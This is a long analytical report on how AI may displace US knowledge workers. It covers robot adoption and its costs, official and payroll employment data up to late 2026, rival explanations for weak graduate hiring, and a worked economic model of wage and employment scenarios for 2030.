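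Liability is a bigger problem for robots than for office software, because robots can injure people directly. An engineer can test a robot that follows a fixed program and certify it as safe, because it does the same thing every time, but a robot that learns may respond to a new situation in a way nobody tested. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) warns that AI makes testing and validation more complex, and calls for clear rules on who is liable. A cautious employer has a reason to wait until courts and insurers settle whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software supplier pays for an accident.

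Some customers also want a person to do the work, which is why Karnofsky included caregiving in his list of lasting human work. An old person may value a carer's company as much as the help with washing. But customers don't mind whether a person or a machine stacked their parcel, and enough people now ride in driverless taxis to suggest that habits can change quickly. Price matters too, since a family that would pay $5 an hour extra for a human carer might not pay $20.

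### Where robots stand in late 2026

Robots are already common in factories. About 4.66 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, and factories installed 542,000 that year, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Industrial robotics in 2025* (2025). The total reached 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 new installations, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China accounted for 59 percent of the 2025 installations and the United States for about 38,500.

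Warehouses come next. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, nearly half of all professional service robots sold. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Most of these machines carry shelves or crates across flat floors, while people still do much of the picking and packing.

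Driverless taxis have moved from trials to ordinary business in some places. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now serves the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there, so the service may still be expensive to run. Its fleet is also small, at roughly 4,000 cars, though *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to increase it fivefold in 14 months. Driverless lorries started later. The US company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the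 wheel in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer.

Humanoid robots do the least work of any robots, despite getting most of the publicity. Estimates of how many are used for real work vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, and Sellers reports that about 30 percent of them went to real-world work, up from 16 percent in 2025. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. TechNode (2026) reported a lower total of 19,100 but put the industrial and commercial share above 70 percent. The first count implies about 7,500 working robots and the second about 13,400. Part of the difference may be due to what "commercial" covers. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026) attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to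 theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots may be used for entertainment.

A robot that has been shipped also may not be doing useful work. According to Nexithon Technologies, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, less than it would earn from renting out two robots for a year at its own price. The company's slides list three robots at GXO's site. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. Sellers notes that each such deployment covers one task in one controlled area.

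The software that controls robots is improving faster than these sales figures suggest. A robot-control model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", into movements. Figure's 56 percent came from a test of such a model in homes that were new to the model. Amazon has built one with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and HumanoidMegaHub reports that it is already in use on 500 robots.

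### How the delay differs between jobs

Taxi drivers in some cities may get no delay, since driverless services are expanding while AI is still spreading through offices. Long-distance lorry driving is also vulnerable because much of it is on motorways. In warehouses, employers control the layout and can run machines through the night, which keeps the hourly cost low. Forklift drivers rank sixth of 774 occupations on the robot exposure index by Sartor and colleagues.

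Home repair has almost none of these advantages. Every house is different, the work involves tight spaces and old parts, and many jobs require a licence. The repairer also spends part of the day travelling. If the $200,000 robot did four hours of useful work a day for 250 days a year, it would cost $80 an hour, even if it worked as fast as a person.

Elderly care has the most demanding safety requirements, and its customers often want a human. It is also expensive to automate, because a robot that serves one person at home is idle for most of the day. If used three hours a day, a $200,000 robot would cost $73 an hour and a $30,000 robot would cost $42, again assuming it works at a person's pace. A care home could lower the hourly cost by sharing a robot among many residents, so automation may come sooner there than in private homes.

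About 20 million of the 61 million Americans in physical and in-person work have production or transport jobs, where the delay before automation looks shortest. The pay that is supposed to cushion the economy could therefore start to shrink, by up to a third, while electricians and carers are still fully employed. Some of the 20 million are less at risk, such as people who assemble small batches or work with soft materials.

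### Published estimates

Few published estimates measure the delay directly. Most are forecasts for one kind of robot, from which a reader has to infer it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who estimated when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at various office and physical tasks. Their combined estimates were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a school essay, 2027 for driving a lorry, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for surgery. This put lorry driving only one year after essay writing, but surgery 27 years after it. The gaps between the dates are now more useful than the dates themselves, because chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023.

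Market researchers base their forecasts on robot sales and on their judgement of what is holding customers back. Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoid robots in full production use in factories and supply chains by 2028, because the technology is immature and does not yet justify its cost. Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, expects the commercial turning point to come after 2032, provided that the robots become reliable and pay for themselves, and that the rules governing them become clearer. He expects shipments for real-world uses to pass 700,000 a year by 2035.

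IDC is more optimistic. In April, its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, based on growth of nearly 95 percent a year. The forecast depends on sustaining that rate for five years, which would turn about 18,500 robots in 2025 into roughly 520,000 in 2030. By October, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, which would require growth of about 110 percent a year.

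If AI automated a large part of office work by 2028, humanoid robots would begin to spread widely at least four years later on Wang's date, or perhaps two years later on IDC's forecast. Neither forecast covers driverless vehicles or wheeled warehouse robots, which are already spreading, and neither includes an estimate of when robots could do most of the work in any occupation.

### The case for a short delay

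The main argument for a short delay is that automating knowledge work also automates robot design. Engineers who write control software, run simulations and design motors are knowledge workers. If AI does their jobs faster and more cheaply, as Amodei expects, robotics could progress faster than it has so far. AI could also make robots much cheaper to install. At present, specialists often have to set up a robot for each new task. With a general control model, the manufacturer can copy a skill learned by one robot to every other robot as software. Sartor and colleagues note that such models could reduce the cost, time and expertise that installation requires.

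Production could then grow quickly. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a California production line in autumn 2026, and Elon Musk told investors it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate is about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole world in 2030. Musk said sales to other companies would start only around the end of 2027. Agility has a factory designed for up to 10,000 robots a year but had built only about ten of its newest model by late 2026.

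The number of humanoid robots shipped by 2035 depends more on how fast shipments grow than on how many ship in the first year. Suppose that manufacturers ship 750,000 humanoids in 2030. If shipments then double every year, the total for 2030 to 2035 is about 47 million. That approaches the number of Americans in physical and in-person work, 61 million, although the robots would be spread around the world. If shipments grow by 30 percent a year, the total is under 10 million, far too few to replace most of those workers. Growth in industrial robots is slower still. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to rise from a little over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 8 percent a year. Its forecasts have been too low before, though. In 2025 it expected 575,000 installations that year.

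Sceptics reply that AI can speed up design much more than the steps that follow. Better engineering doesn't shorten a six-month safety trial. Factories need machine tools, motors and trained staff before they can multiply their output, and customers want to see robots make money at one site before they order them for fifty. GXO began paying for Digit in 2024 and still expects to wait a couple of years for a return. This is a good argument that the delay will be longer than a year or two for most physical jobs, but a weaker argument that it will be longer than five to ten years, since that would leave time for several rounds of trials and new factories.

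Displaced office workers could also lengthen the delay by competing for physical jobs and pushing down pay. If the cost of a warehouse worker fell from $30.50 an hour to $25, the robot in the cost example would have to do 3,200 hours of human work a year to break even, instead of about 2,600. Employers would have less reason to buy it, but the workers who kept their jobs would earn less.

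## What employment data show up to late 2026

By late 2026, neither official statistics nor payroll records showed mass job losses among American knowledge workers. Employment had fallen considerably among young people entering occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. If AI is the reason, displacement has begun. But interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time, and researchers disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

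### Official statistics for November 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate for graduates was even lower. Both rates come from a monthly household survey and leave out some of the people AI is most likely to hurt.

| Measure | November 2025 | November 2026 | What it misses |
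|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% | People who have stopped looking for work |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% | Most new graduates, who are under 25 |
| Labour-force participation (share of people aged 16 and over who have or want work and are looking) | 62.5% | 61.8% | Why people left: retirement, study or discouragement |
| People employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million | Moves into worse or lower-paid jobs |

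An accountant who loses a job and becomes a taxi driver still counts as employed, so workers could lose a good deal of pay without unemployment rising. The national rate can also be low while one part of the economy has lost many jobs. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* points out that unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2006, when US factories had 3 million fewer jobs than in 2000.

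The fall in participation makes the lower unemployment rate less reassuring. Over the year the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, but the number with jobs also fell slightly, and 2.2 million more people were outside the labour force. If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent and all the extra people had been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5.1 percent. That figure probably overstates the weakness, because some of these people retired or went to college, and only 5.5 million of the 105 million people outside the labour force wanted a job. Participation has hardly changed since January, so part of the drop may come from the update to the survey's population estimates that the bureau normally makes around the start of the year.

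A separate survey of employers found 6,000 fewer jobs in November, after average gains of 67,000 a month over the previous year, 30,000 of them in health care. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, while manufacturers have added 117,000 since December. The survey sorts jobs by industry, counting a hospital's billing clerks as health care and a bank's security guards as finance, so these figures are only a rough sign that office work is weaker than physical work.

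New graduates have done much worse than the headline rates suggest. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The review also reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, which is no sign of AI-driven lay-offs. But the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so this comparison leaves out anyone who has never had one.

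### Payroll records

Payroll data cover enough workers to separate age groups within occupations, so they can show what happens to people at the start of their careers. ADP runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 task ratings produced by GPT-4.

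Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4 percent. The researchers conclude that AI has not caused widespread displacement across the economy.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

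The effect on total employment is small. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The 21 missing jobs per 100 therefore come to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs at these firms. These are starter jobs, so their share of total pay is even smaller.

Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed staff. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations leave their jobs has fallen at least as much as the rate for other young workers. Reduced hiring can still shrink a firm's junior staff quickly. A firm that hires 100 graduates aged 22 every year, each of whom stays in the age group for four years, has 400 junior staff. If it hires only 80 a year, it will have 320 after four years without laying anyone off. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment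 claims by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) that found suggestive evidence of higher lay-off rates among exposed graduates.

Employment seems to depend partly on how people use AI in an occupation. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on tasks that users hand over to Claude had about 10 percent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The link weakens with age. Greater use of AI as a helper had no clear link to young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. This pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work alone, and is the paper's best evidence that AI has affected employment.

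Base pay has barely diverged between more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in well-paid office jobs. But stable pay in an occupation doesn't help graduates who can't get into it. *Graduating into Disruption (2026)*, a US Census Bureau working paper on college majors, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates starting in lower-paying sectors, so other jobs did absorb some of them, as the cushioning argument predicts, but at lower pay. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that for some graduates, especially in computer science, the market is as hard as it would be in a major recession.

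### Education, earlier trends and the sample

Between November 2022 and June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a sample starting in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

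This could mean that something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, has damaged the market for graduates. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, because generative AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so the most exposed jobs are often graduate jobs. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation's workforce. Comparing only occupations with few graduates avoids much of this problem. Among these, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones.

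Employment in exposed occupations was also moving differently from employment in other jobs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in them rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so the end of the boom doesn't explain them.

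The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. The sample contains few very small firms, too few restaurants and shops, and only firms that survived the whole period. If a young programmer joined a start-up instead of a large company, the data could show a lost job. The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data, and its margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger in typical office industries than in the economy as a whole.

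### The missing white-collar jobs

A longer comparison suggests a bigger loss. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on the trend line. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

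The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the growth rate assumed for the trend line, and a small change in that rate has a large effect after seven years. If annual growth after 2019 had been half a percentage point lower, for instance because the working-age population was growing more slowly, the trend line would have reached only about 32.3 million.

| Comparison | Missing jobs |
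|---|---|
| Employment stays at its April 2023 level | 0.7 million |
| Growth continues at the 2005–19 pace | 1.5 million |
| The same, but half a point a year slower after 2019 | about 0.4 million |
| Growth continues from April 2023 at 49,000 jobs a month | about 2.4 million after three years |

The last row uses figures from Axios for a slightly larger group, the 34 million jobs in finance, information and professional and business services. These sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month, a difference of 68,000. That decade includes the pandemic hiring boom and ends at the peak, so its average overstates normal growth.

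Over-hiring could explain much of the fall from the peak. But a correction would only return employment to the old trend, and employment is 1.5 million below it. If the old trend is a fair guide, something else must also have slowed growth. Whatever the baseline, it is unusual for these sectors to lose jobs outside a recession.

Neither estimate covers all knowledge work, which employs about 102 million people on the broad definition. The sectors Axios counted include office cleaners and security guards but leave out accountants who work for hospitals or factories. The 4.4 million jobs gained elsewhere are not evidence that former office workers moved into them, since many went to other people.

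### Job advertisements and firms that use AI

Job postings can show changes in employers' hiring plans before payroll data do. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and classify them by whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time they take. The average exposure of advertised jobs to generative AI fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

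Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they take exposed tasks out of the jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up only 40 percent of postings and their exposure is down to 0.5, so the average falls by 0.08 to 0.32. The smaller share of analyst postings alone would lower the average by 0.04, and the rewritten analyst jobs alone would lower it by 0.05. Together these exceed the actual fall by 0.01 because the rewriting now applies to a smaller share of postings.

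From the third quarter of 2023, the shift towards less exposed jobs explained 52 percent of the actual decline, rewritten jobs explained 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two explained the rest. Much of the adjustment was therefore a change in what workers do rather than in how many there are. Senior postings adjusted earlier than junior ones, which does not fit well with the idea that AI affects beginners first. But the study measures shares of postings, so it cannot show whether employers advertised fewer jobs in total.

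Other data on job postings are mixed. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed. But SIEPR reports that postings for software developers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. Employers may want programmers again but prefer experienced ones.

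Firms that adopt AI have generally not shrunk. Among business customers of the payments company Ramp, employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after a firm adopted AI, according to a study described by SIEPR. The consultancy PwC likewise found that headcount grew faster at AI-heavy companies than at the least exposed ones (Fortune, 2026). These comparisons don't prove that AI creates jobs, because expanding firms have more money to spend on new software. A firm that adopts AI might also grow by taking customers from competitors, who then cut staff. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses.

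### Denmark and the United Kingdom

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses Danish data to link workers' use of AI to their employers and pay. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed which tasks people did and how they used their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is good evidence against early harm to people already in work, but weaker evidence about beginners, because a study that starts from workers who use AI will tend to miss applicants who never got a job.

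British results are closer to those of the American payroll study. Klein Teeselink (2025) found that AI reduced the hiring of young people in the occupations exposed to it. The two countries' results are compatible if employers have kept their staff but become more reluctant to hire, although differences in method could also explain the results.

### Rival explanations of weak hiring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow to expand. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations was already falling between those dates. AI is very unlikely to have caused that early decline, because the models of 2022 could do so little. An earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes and found that the decline for young workers became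 notable only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms used it.

Interest rates explain the later decline less well. Construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity narrows the payroll gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office employers.

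Pandemic over-hiring is a good explanation for the cuts at technology companies, which took on many people in 2021, but it probably doesn't explain the whole payroll gap. The gap is almost as large without computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Exposed jobs also continued to fall after returning to their pre-pandemic position by late 2022.

Remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring became much smaller once they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, the same adjustment shrinks the link only from 18 points to 15. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, but the question remains unsettled.

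A general reluctance to hire would hurt young people even without AI. Since 2022 US employers have hired and dismissed few people, which hurts those without a job most. Graduates are especially vulnerable because they enter their occupations at 22 or later, whereas many shop and warehouse workers of that age were hired years ago. But the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, which suggests that exposure to AI also matters.

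Lower immigration can explain slow job growth without high unemployment. The population aged 16 and over grew by about 1.2 million in the year to November 2026. With participation at 61.8 percent and unemployment at 4.0 percent, the economy needed only about 58,000 extra jobs a month to keep up, and it added 67,000. If the population had grown twice as fast, that gain would have meant rising unemployment. Lower immigration may also explain some of the missing white-collar jobs, but it does not obviously explain why young people lost ground in jobs exposed to AI in particular, since immigrants also do much of the country's building, farming and cleaning.

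Differences between states add some support for AI as a cause. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and fell least in the states with the least. But the high-use states may also have more technology firms and more remote work. AI has probably contributed to the decline since about 2024, but these studies can't establish whether it accounts for a fifth of the gap or most of it.

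### The disagreement between Amodei and McCrory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of economics have publicly drawn very different lessons. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how his position then changed. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can expand to fill people's time. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

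Economist Peter McCrory, who helped develop Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and workers whose tasks people often give to Claude had not become unemployed faster than others. He thinks this is because no occupation in the official database has all its tasks done by Claude, and because complex work still needs a knowledgeable person to direct the software and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

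McCrory accepts that young people have found it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to put all the blame on AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, he points out that the United States has been through its largest labour-market slowdown on record without a recession.

McCrory is right about the present, but his data don't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2030. For unemployment to reach even 10 percent by then, the number of people out of work would have to rise by about 10 million, or an average of about 240,000 a month from November 2026. It is not currently rising at anything like that rate. The forecast for entry-level jobs is closer to what has happened, but still far from it. If the payroll shortfall kept growing at its recent pace of about 4 points in 11 months, it would reach about 36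 percent in May 2030.

Projecting current trends forward in a straight line may be misleading, however, because the effects of a new technology can arrive late. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but that productivity gains became visible only in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised work and retrained staff. If AI follows the same pattern at a faster pace, employment could look stable for several years and then change quickly. In September, Anthropic published scenarios for 2030 that allowed for both 15 percent growth and mass unemployment, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

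McCrory's one-year forecast can be checked in July 2027. He proposes watching for unemployment to rise faster among exposed workers than among others. That measure leaves out people who never got a first job, so a further fall in the hiring of young workers would probably be an earlier sign.

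## Whether other jobs can take in displaced office workers, and at what pay

Employers have adjusted to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, so economists do not yet have a large group of displaced office workers to track into new jobs. They have to rely on models and on evidence from earlier lay-offs. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, physical and in-person jobs gain both workers and pay as AI spreads through offices, but pay in those jobs rises most when displaced office workers cannot get into them.

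### How the model works

The model divides jobs into knowledge work, which AI can do or speed up, and all other work, which it cannot. The tasks in the two groups are complements, so making one kind cheaper raises demand for the other. For example, if AI makes drawings, permits and cost estimates cheap, developers will put up more buildings and need more roofers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strong this effect is. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so if one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 5 percent more of it. They then spend a smaller share of their money on the cheap task and a larger share on tasks that only people can do. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and a higher value would mean smaller gains for builders and cooks.

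When AI takes over knowledge tasks, employers want fewer knowledge workers at the old rate of pay. They would keep everyone if pay fell immediately, but in the model only half of the necessary fall happens within a year. In the meantime, employers leave posts unfilled and lay people off. The unemployed look for work both inside and outside their own occupational group, but an hour of searching outside it is only a fraction as effective. Employers in the growing occupations also need time to create and advertise new posts.

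The results compare each scenario with a "no-AI path", in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent. In the model's long run, everyone finds work again and pay is the same in both groups, but the scenarios stop in 2030, well before that happens.

### The middle scenario by hand

A short formula gives the approximate growth in other jobs once workers have finished moving:

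growth of other jobs ≈ (1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)mda

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the middle scenario |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of all the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect | 0.30 |
| d | How often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks | 0.40 |
| a | Productivity gain when they do, in logarithms (0.45 means 57 percent more output per hour) | 0.45 |
| ψ | Share of that use in which AI does the task alone | 0.75 |
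| ρ | New human tasks created for each task automated | 0.25 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.50 |

Firms use AI for 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all the work in the economy. AI does three-quarters of this work alone, which takes 9 percent of all tasks away from workers. New tasks offset a quarter of that loss, leaving a net loss of 6.75 percent, the first term of the formula.

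The second term covers the 3 percent of tasks in which AI helps a worker. These tasks now need less labour, but they also cost less, so customers want more of them. With σ at 0.5, the extra demand uses up half of the labour saved. The other half is 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.45, or about 0.7 percent.

The displaced workers spread across the remaining human tasks, so employment in every unaffected occupation grows by about 7.4 percent. Knowledge work starts with 62.4 percent of employment and other work with 37.6 percent, so 7.4 percent growth in other work reduces knowledge employment by 7.4 × 37.6 ÷ 62.4, or about 4.5 percent. At late-2026 employment levels, about 4.5 million people would have to move from knowledge work to other work.

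The full simulation shows a smaller fall in knowledge employment, 3.9 percent, mostly because it measures change since mid-2026, while the formula measures change since 2024. By mid-2026 the formula already implies a fall of about half a point. Knowledge workers' pay also drops relative to other pay during the transition, so employers keep some people they would otherwise have let go. Other occupations grow by 4.6 percent in the simulation, well short of 7.4 percent, because many potential workers are still looking for jobs.

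These percentages are relative to a labour force that grows by a third of a percent a year. The actual number of knowledge workers would fall by a little under 3 percent between mid-2026 and 2030.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change, and do not say how likely each one is. The substantial scenario is the middle one worked through above.

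| Start of 2030 | Modest | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use it for them (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of use that is full automation (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
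| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total pay of knowledge workers, compared with the no-AI path | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Total labour income, compared with the no-AI path | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

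In the extreme scenario, one in five knowledge jobs disappears, yet workers as a whole earn slightly more than they would have without AI. Only workers outside knowledge jobs gain, so the scenario supports the cushioning argument less strongly than it first appears to. For every $100 that all workers would have earned without AI, knowledge workers' pay falls from about $62 to $43, while other workers' pay rises from $38 to a little over $57.

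Almost all of that offset comes from higher pay for people who were never in office jobs. If other occupations took on the same number of new workers but paid the same wages as they would without AI, total labour income would be about 14 percent lower than without AI. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would exceed the annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Total pay can therefore remain stable while a very large number of households lose most of their income.

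The model also starts both groups at the same pay, which makes the result look too favourable. The News' *Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026) reports a calculation by The Economist that American white-collar workers earn about a third more than blue-collar workers of similar age, education and background. If knowledge workers earned a third more per head, they would receive 69 percent of all pay instead of 62 percent. Applying the extreme scenario's percentage changes to these shares turns the 0.5 percent gain in labour income into a loss of about 5 percent. This correction is rough, because different starting pay would change other parts of the model too, but it suggests that workers would have less to spend than the model implies.

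Wages also depend on how easily firms can add capital, such as computers and buildings. The model assumes they can do so fairly easily, partly because investors around the world finance data centres and builders finish them within a year or two. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it, because owners of scarce capital would collect more of the gains. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which capital is scarce and AI replaces many workers but is only moderately better at their tasks. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would have earned.

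### Higher pay or more openings

In the extreme scenario, pay in other jobs rises by a third because employers there want far more workers than they can get. The model's full formula implies that these occupations would grow by about 39 percent if people could move freely, but the unemployment figures imply that they grow by only about 13 percent. At today's employment levels, roughly 22 million knowledge jobs disappear and other occupations add about 8 million.

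A simple relationship in the model connects pay to the number of newcomers:

growth of other pay ≈ (growth of output − growth of other jobs) ÷ σ

In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent above the no-AI path (0.28 in logarithms), and employment in other jobs is up by about 0.13 in logarithms. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by σ, which is 0.5, gives 0.30, or a pay rise of about 35 percent, compared with 34 percent in the simulation. If σ were 1, with the same output and hiring, pay would rise by only about 16 percent.

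If displaced workers could all move to other jobs immediately, pay in every occupation in the model would be about 7 percent higher than on the no-AI path. Total labour income would also be about 7 percent higher, instead of 0.5 percent. Workers as a whole would be much better off, but builders and carers would lose most of the 34 percent pay rise they would otherwise get. The cushioning argument needs physical jobs to keep paying and to take in office workers, but the more office workers they take in, the smaller the pay rise they can offer.

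How quickly office pay falls matters almost as much as who can change occupation. The table shows the extreme scenario with different speeds of adjustment.

| Knowledge workers' pay adjusts | Knowledge workers' wages | Other workers' wages | Unemployment, knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
| By half the gap each year (standard case) | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
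| By a quarter of the gap each year | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% |
| By a tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

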